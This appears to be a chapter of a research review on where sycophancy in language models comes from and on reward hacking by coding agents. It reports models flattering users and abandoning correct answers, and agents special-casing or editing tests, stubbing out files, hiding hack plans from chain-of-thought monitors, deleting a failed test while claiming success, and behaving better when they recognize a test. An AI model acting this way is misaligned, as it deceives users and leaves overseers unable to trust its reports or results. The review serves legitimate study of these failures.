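Li and colleagues attribute length growth under verifiable rewards to inefficient reasoning. Additional steps can slightly raise the chance of a correct final answer, and a reward that depends only on that answer does not penalize them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve code written by language models, describes another cause in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. In its original form, GRPO averages each answer's update over the answer's tokens. If one wrong answer is twice as long as another, each of its tokens receives half the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly, even when the grading program makes no mistakes.

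## Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. Researchers often blame it on RLHF, because raters like replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy exploits it. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls it a basic form of reward hacking. But some models were sycophantic before any RLHF, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour counts as reward-model exploitation.

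Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. If raters would have preferred a correction but the reward model scored agreement higher, the error is in the reward model. If the raters preferred agreement, the error is theirs, like the preference for copied summaries on Reddit in 2019. But the model may have learned to agree before RLHF began, from its pretraining text or from the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning, in which case it is not exploiting a grader. The distinction also affects how to interpret later experiments in which training starts from sycophancy and ends in tampering.

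### Agreement without RLHF

Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each question, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion about politics, philosophy or language research, and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. The score is the share of answers that match the user's opinion.

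nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, describes the main result as a dramatic rise with model size that hardly depended on the amount of RLHF. Large models agreed with the user even after zero steps of it. Wei and colleagues describe the effect of RLHF in two ways, once as an increase in sycophancy and once as no reduction and sometimes an increase. On any of these readings, RLHF did not remove the behaviour, and much of it was there beforehand.

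nostalgebraist found this startling. A *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, has no obvious reason to expect that the assistant in a transcript will share the user's opinions. On the questions about language research, OpenAI's base models matched the user only slightly more often than chance. The original davinci model did so 53.7% of the time, and a commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two of OpenAI's later tuned models were clearly sycophantic. One of the 2022 paper's authors suggested that the two analyses had scored the answers differently, but nostalgebraist rescored them and got very similar results.

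Wei and colleagues found a pattern closer to Anthropic's in Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion one. *Instruction tuning*, which is supervised training on examples of instructions and good responses, with no reward model, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training examples may not have taught the models to tell a user's opinions from instructions.

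The instruction-tuned models also agreed with claims they could recognize as false. Asked about the statement "1 + 1 = 956446", all but the smallest disagreed almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with it, all of them tended to switch to agreeing.

Further supervised training largely fixed this. Wei and colleagues wrote examples in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, and removed claims that the model could not already judge correctly. After 1,000 training steps, the larger models rejected the false sums whatever the user said. The smallest model began to agree with all the false sums, perhaps because it had only been guessing which claims were true. Supervised examples can therefore create or remove sycophancy without any reward to exploit.

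### What raters and the Claude 2 reward model preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case that human feedback plays a role in sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested two versions of Claude, two GPT models and Llama 2, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it (*feedback sycophancy*) and changed their answers to fit a belief the user mentioned (*answer sycophancy*). They also repeated users' mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet (*mimicry*), and often gave up correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

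To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data Anthropic had used to train reward models. They used GPT-4 to label how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. It predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in held-out comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

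Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor. Raters also favoured truthful replies. With everything else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

This is evidence of rater error, since it concerns what people chose, but the measure is broad. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian recipe for a user who doesn't eat meat would count as agreement, but it would also be the better answer. Some of the estimated effect may therefore come from raters rewarding replies that paid attention to what the user wanted.

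### Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues next optimized against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For each prompt, the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the highest-scoring one.

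For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" reward model from the same network. Before each conversation, they inserted a request for truthful replies that ignore the user's opinions and mistakes, followed by the assistant's promise to comply. The ordinary reward model consistently chose more sycophantic replies than this one did. Since both used the same network, ignorance of the facts alone can't explain the ordinary model's choices.

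However, selecting replies with the ordinary reward model reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model. In an older 52-billion-parameter model trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, and mimicry showed no clear trend.

Mimicry thus fell under best-of-*n* and rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The starting policy and the prompts also differed, so the reward model alone does not determine whether mimicry rises or falls. Sharma and colleagues point out that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, which is a weaker claim than that the reward model created it.

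### Convincing wrong answers

In their last experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared sycophantic replies with short corrections that only said the user was wrong and with fuller ones that explained why. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best.

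The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias towards agreement, because it compares a bare correction with a detailed reply that another reward model had picked from thousands. Fuller corrections are a fairer test, and the reward model usually scored them above the sycophantic reply. For the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

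People showed a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one sycophantic and one a fuller correction. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no mistake of their own to defend. Their errors may have come from not knowing which reply was true, without any influence from flattery.

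Results for the hardest group need some caution. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, and they acknowledge that a few may be true. Those would tend to fall in the hardest group, and agreeing with a user who stated one would be correct.

The researchers also sampled replies from a model they had prompted to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among them. This reduced sycophancy overall, but even with 4,096 replies per prompt, about 75% of the chosen replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A scorer that always preferred truthful replies would have left about 25%.

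### When optimization increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when training on a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. The analysis assumes that RLHF reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty. Under this assumption, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

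Suppose that when a user says Sydney is the capital, the starting policy agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Every agreeing reply scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. The weight of the agreeing replies rises by a factor of 2.72, from 0.20 to 0.54, while the weight of the corrections stays at 0.80. After rescaling, the policy agrees 40% of the time. If the scores are reversed, agreement falls from 20% to 8%.

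For light optimization, when β is large, the change is approximately

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(A, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}),$$

where *A* is 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if not, *p* is the starting policy's rate of agreement, and the last two terms are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to score higher than corrections among the replies that the starting policy would write.

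If β is 10 and agreeing replies score 1 point higher, agreement rises by about 1.6 percentage points when it starts at 20%, but by only 0.1 percentage points when it starts at 1%. The bias in the reward multiplies the policy's existing tendency to agree, so it has little effect if the policy almost never agreed with false claims before RLHF.

The effect of strong optimization depends on more than average scores. Suppose 20% of replies agree with the user and the rest correct them. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, the tenth is persuasive enough to score 5, and every correction scores 1. Agreeing replies average only 0.5, so light optimization (β = 10) reduces agreement slightly, to 19.4%. But under stronger optimization (β = 1), the persuasive replies become 148 times as likely relative to those that score 0, and agreement rises to 59%. Sharma and colleagues had built persuasive replies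 much like these for their test of misconceptions.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in average reward back to the raters. It depends on the average *log-odds* that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction, which is not the same as how often they do so. Suppose ten agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction. If nine win 55% of the time and the tenth wins only 5%, the nine have log-odds of about 0.2 each and the tenth about −2.9. The average is −0.11, so the learned reward is on average slightly higher for the correction, even though raters slightly prefer the agreeing reply in nine of the ten pairs.

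The researchers also speculate that raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They predict that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, but they did not test this.

They tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-*n* sampling made a separate model more sycophantic as *n* grew, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic. A reward model that favours correction on most prompts but agreement on a large minority could well produce mixed trends like those Sharma and colleagues found.

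Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences, not from a failure of reward modelling, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, which excludes most reward-model error. Their experiments used existing reward models without asking raters about the same replies, so the bias on those prompts could have come from people's preferences or from reward-model error.

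### Two kinds of sycophancy in the training stages

If preference training creates sycophancy, models should show little of it before that training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on prompts containing misleading cues, such as a suggested answer. Four of the base models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one between 11 and 280 times each, while their tuned versions did so more than 5,000 times each. The fifth, Qwen2.5, switched more often before tuning than after. This might be because its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

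This comparison shows that tuning matters but does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) examined 13 saved models from five families, including the intermediate stages for two of those families. It argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had measured two different behaviours.

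One form of sycophancy is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues measured how strongly a model favored its own answer and how far the claim shifted that preference. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The right answer is three times as likely, which is a lead of 1.1 in natural logarithms. A tuned model that gives them 95% and 1% has a lead of 4.6. If the claim reduces both leads by 2, only the base model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both models equally.

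By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to someone described as usually wrong. The researchers chose ten comparisons between kinds of claim and checked them in each family on four sets of questions. The difference ran in the same direction in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option also made the model more likely to choose it, so part of the effect was not deference. Tuning made models switch answers less often in this test. That contradicts the counts from Gupta and colleagues, who used some of the same base models with different prompts, and neither study explains the difference.

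The other behaviour is changing an answer after the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when both were equally confident in them. When the user instead named another answer, the tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

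Models were already giving way to users by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave way most, and preference training reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, the behaviour increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues therefore attribute it to tuning as a whole, with the details depending on the developers' recipe.

### How much preference training added

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) used three tests to follow three open model families through training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the second is the opinion test from 2022, and the third covers flattery and undue acceptance in personal advice. The table gives the sycophancy scores in percent.

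| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
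| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the supervised models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

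The 92% figure understates the contribution of preference training on the opinion test, where a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu 3's score rose 21.4 points between its base and final versions, and about a third of that gain came from preference training. For OLMo 3, more than half of the gain came after preference training, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The older account does not explain that later gain.

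Two features of these families limit what the study can show about RLHF. Their preference training used DPO or a related method, so no policy was trained against a separate reward model. Much of the supervised data also came from other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias in preferences could have reached the open models this way. Their results show that sycophancy was present before each model's own preference training, which is narrower than the claim in the title.

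They also estimated how strongly each dataset activates a pattern inside the model that is linked to sycophancy. The averages were broadly similar for supervised and preference data, and models saw between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples. But in all three families, preferred replies activated the pattern more than rejected ones, so preference training did push toward sycophancy.

### Sycophancy from neutral comparisons

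In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3. They asked the model factual questions it could answer, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

The test used by Yang and colleagues is poorly suited to detecting such a rise. Its challenges always named a wrong answer and sometimes cited an invented article to support it. Yao and colleagues found that naming an alternative could overturn nearly every answer in some models, which leaves later training little room to raise the rate. Half of the challenges also came before the question, so the score mixed deference to a claim with giving way to an objection. Another explanation for the base models' high scores is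 that, after each challenge that followed the question, they saw a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which suggests that a change is expected. All three studies agree that the standard preference training reduced giving way in Tülu 3.

To find the cause of the rise, Blank and colleagues examined the comparisons used to train OLMo 3. In almost half of them, the developers had treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, without judging the answers themselves. In the researchers' test, the larger model gave way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%.

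A language model judged every pair and found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, the developers' labels favoured it 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' account requires preferred replies to agree with users more often than rejected ones, but here they were measured as agreeing slightly less often.

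DPO makes the policy more like the model that wrote the preferred replies and less like the one that wrote the rejected replies. Blank and colleagues argue that this can pass on habits that don't appear in any individual pair of replies. Across 15 pairs of source models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised training on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so counting examples, as Yang and colleagues did, understates what preference training can do. The finding covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, but within those limits it shows that preference training can create sycophancy even when no human rater preferred agreement and no reward model scored it wrongly.

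In light of the 2026 studies, the older account describes one of several causes of sycophancy. Human comparisons can favour agreement, and optimization amplifies that bias if the reward contains it. But deference to claims can also come from pretraining, and supervised examples can teach a model to give way. None of the studies that traced training stages followed a model through reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so they do not measure how much that process added to sycophancy in the assistants of 2022 and 2023.

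### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved a change in the reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

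A reward can therefore restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it. If users gave a thumbs-up to flattering replies, the new signal recorded their approval correctly, and the fault was closer to rater error than to reward-model error. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and reported no test that isolated the new signal, so the case is weaker evidence about causes than the controlled experiments.

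The checks before release relied on the same kind of approval as the reward, a weakness that Ziegler and colleagues called perilous in 2019. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the users' response. It has since said that it will add such tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

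## Coding agents and their tests, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, developers relied more and more on verifiable rewards, such as whether code passes a test, to train *reasoning models*. These are language models, like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, that write out long chains of working before they answer. Verifiable rewards seemed much harder to exploit than a reward model because code passes a test only if it produces the required output, whereas users give a thumbs-up to whatever they like. Coding agents still exploited them, using methods that no chatbot trained with RLHF could have used.

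### What a program can check

A test suite has no learned blind spots, because it isn't fitted to examples as a reward model is fitted to comparisons. It runs a strange program as faithfully as an ordinary one, however long training has lasted, and each run takes little compute. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) add that in mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with the known one, the reward and the goal are nearly the same, which leaves no loophole.

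*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how the team builds tasks for *coding agents*, language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Each task starts from a repair that developers have already made to a public software project. An automated pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it and returns the project to its broken state. The agent gets a written description of the problem and earns the reward if its own repair passes the tests. The pipeline keeps a task only if the tests fail on the broken project and pass with the developers' repair.

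That check does not guarantee that the tests match the description. The Qwen team found tests of functions unrelated to the stated task, and tests that required code to repeat a spelling mistake from the original. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a 2024 review of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, in which reviewers flagged 38.3% of sampled tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Rejecting valid solutions penalizes the policy for correct work, while tests that accept bad code give it something to exploit.

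### A function that knows three answers

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the tests try "tree", "sky" and "banana". A policy could write this:

```
def count_vowels(word):
    answers = {"tree": 2, "sky": 0, "banana": 3}
    return answers[word]
```

The function passes all three tests and stops with an error on any other word. This is special-casing, and it earns the same reward as a function that counts vowels because the tests, though correct, cover only those three words.

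Testing a fourth word that the policy cannot see would expose the trick, and choosing new words on every run would defeat it. Like the new comparisons in the Atari experiments, new tests cover behaviour that the grader had not yet examined. But hiding a test only helps if the agent can't find it, and in some environments a coding agent can use its access to files and commands to read the tests, edit them or look up the finished repair.

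Anthropic reported special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* recounts a case in which the company asked the model to speed up a program for training neural networks. Claude made the program seven times faster, but its further changes failed some numerical checks, so it wrote the expected numbers into the program.

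### Frontier models in 2025

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reported reward hacking during the training of an OpenAI reasoning model. Each task gave the model a partly written software project to edit until all its tests passed. In one run, a library caused an error, so the model replaced it with a dummy version, then did the same to 19 other files until every test passed.

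The model often wrote its plan down first. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes some of this reasoning, including "simplest hack" and "Let's hack." A second model can read such reasoning and flag the cheating. When OpenAI penalized whatever the second model flagged, the model in training learned to exploit this grader too. It stopped mentioning its hacks but carried out only slightly fewer of them.

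METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in models after training. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3, which hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. In some cases it returned a correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and in others it changed the scoring program so that any answer would pass.

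METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder. The true hacking rates may be higher than those reported. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model read the transcripts. When METR compared the two methods on an older model's runs, each missed hacks that the other caught.

Instructions to solve a task legitimately made little difference to how often o3 planned a hack. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat. The rate was 70% when METR told it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked for methods the task's designer would have intended. The gap between 70% and 95% is only five runs, too few to rank the instructions, but none of them came close to stopping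 the behaviour.

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of what a boat race was for, but METR thinks o3 often knew what the user wanted. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its hacks were what the user had intended.

o3 was not being trained during METR's tests, so they are indirect evidence about reward hacking in the strict sense. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and then cheated on similar tasks. In its own study, OpenAI observed the behaviour during training, but neither OpenAI nor METR could trace how it began.

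### From a few bad examples to a habit

Khalifa and colleagues built an environment small enough to trace reward exploitation, using the Countdown puzzle. A player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 36, a solution is (5 + 7) × 3. The model receives two files and can rewrite both. One contains the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other contains the test.

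The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a separate program checks exactly. An answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack. The researchers used the true reward to measure hacking, not to train the model.

The researchers first trained eight open-weight models directly with reinforcement learning. Only two learned to hack, while the others got better at the puzzles despite the loophole. The researchers then began instead with supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, as many developers do. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and the filter kept those solutions because it checked only whether they passed the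 test.

After this supervised training, the models still hardly ever hacked. But during reinforcement learning, the hacking rate climbed to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had hacked without the examples. In a final evaluation, it exceeded 96%. Some models gave up correct methods they had already learned, so the proxy reward rose while the true reward collapsed. The 2020 summarization study had found the same divergence with a reward model, though it used human opinion as the check rather than arithmetic, as here.

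The examples also affected how the models cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Removing the hacks from the examples before supervised training kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. The few bad examples had therefore caused this model's later hacking. Their effect varied by model. Llama3.1-8B never started hacking, and several smaller models hacked in less than 20% of attempts. In further tests with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, three small models started hacking sooner when the share of hacks was larger.

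Khalifa and colleagues then gave three trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They counted hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning.

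On HumanEval, the models mostly special-cased the visible tests, whereas on Countdown they had learned to edit the tests. The researchers conclude that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit the reward. A language model did the counting, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both settings involve code and tests, so the result does not show whether a model that learns to please a judge will go on to game a test.

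### How often each shortcut pays

Larger agents work in environments with many more possible shortcuts. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review looked for seven kinds of shortcut in attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models, at its training tasks. The team had already *hardened* the environment, or closed known loopholes, by deleting any project history that might reveal the repair and cutting off internet access for tasks that did not need it. The table shows how many attempts included each kind of shortcut and how many of those passed the tests. An attempt could include more than one kind.

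| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Shaping a repair around the evaluation | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the repair elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
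| All attempts | – | 60.0% |

Attempts that included any of the first five behaviours passed less often than average, which the Qwen team takes as a sign that hardening had reduced the advantage of those behaviours. But hardening had not removed the reward for searching for the answer. Attempts in which the agent did this passed more often, especially when it retrieved a finished solution.

The low pass rates do not prove that the other shortcuts were useless, because an agent may be more likely to try a shortcut when it is stuck and would probably have failed anyway. Some evidence for this comes from text games in which Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable loopholes, described in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. When they made three of the games progressively harder, most of the five models they tested hacked more. Forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

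Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested frontier models on unseen software problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems, and some searched in increasingly specialized ways. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers. That would fit the Countdown-Code results and explain why an agent keeps searching when there is no leaked answer to find.

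### Watching how the agent works

Because a test suite checks only the finished code, the Qwen team added a monitor to catch answers that an agent had looked up. The monitor checked the whole record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and reduced the reward for a match. After each stretch of training, the team used a model to review new attempts and added any recurring tricks to the list.

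The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. Training with the monitor raised the share of attempts that passed the tests without triggering it from 40.2% to 60.5% on average, and lowered the share that passed but triggered it from 28.6% to 0.6%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of these two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

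The training curves support the same conclusion. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while honest success fell sharply. This is overoptimization against a reward that doesn't use a model of human preferences. The comparison is weakened because the monitor both helped train the policy and measured the result, so a policy that had learned to evade it would look honest. Regular updates to the list make this less likely, but OpenAI's experience with penalizing written reasoning shows that it can happen.

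METR would rather have developers use a monitor to find loopholes and then close them. Zeng and colleagues worked this way on their benchmark of long software projects. Because the agent's code may be hostile, the grading program rebuilds the software from source and runs it without permission to read the expected outputs or write the score. While looking for weaknesses, the researchers found that code that only stored its answers to repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the real solution. The grading program now changes the inputs on every timed run, but each loophole of this kind can be closed only after someone discovers it.

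### Do abler models hack more?

Rogero concludes that reward hacking has become more sophisticated as models have improved, but that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. The coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks cannot be passed honestly, more capable models also generally hacked more often, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models hacked less.

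These results may reflect opposing effects. A more capable model gets stuck less often, so it has fewer occasions to cheat on a fixed set of tasks. But it can also carry out exploits that a weaker model could not, and developers give it harder tasks. Rogero cites another benchmark on which some models behaved well on standard tasks but hacked on harder versions.

On very long tasks, cheating is common enough to distort measurements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers its tests of the most capable internal models at four companies. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying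 to learn how their work was scored.

METR (2026) also tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

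GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, because more dangerous behaviour would probably have been visible too. It said that a sharp drop in detected cheating could be a worse sign if later models had learned to avoid detection.

A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark described in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The next lowest rate was about 30%, for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, adding a line saying that this was a test of behaviour cut Fable's rate from 34% to 7%, while the same line had hardly affected its predecessor. Fable also seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. These results are tentative and come from a few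 days' work, but they suggest that part of the improvement may depend on the model recognizing a test.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides a check that does not depend on a benchmark, because it examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that the conversion was complete, which could have misled the user but did not game a test suite.

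### Judges for work that tests cannot grade

A web page can run without errors and still look terrible. For such tasks, developers use a *judging model*, a language model that scores the work. It often scores against a *rubric*, a list of specific points to check. The Qwen team's rubrics for web pages averaged about 26 points per task, on matters such as function, content and appearance. A judging model can take its criteria from written instructions, whereas the reward models of 2019 to 2023 learned theirs from thousands of comparisons. But it is still a neural network and can be wrong about the work it scores.

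On 671 web tasks, the Qwen team's judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual match-ups between models. Ties may account for some of the disagreement. The gap still matters because reinforcement learning rewards single outputs, so it is exposed to scoring errors that would cancel in an average over hundreds of tasks.

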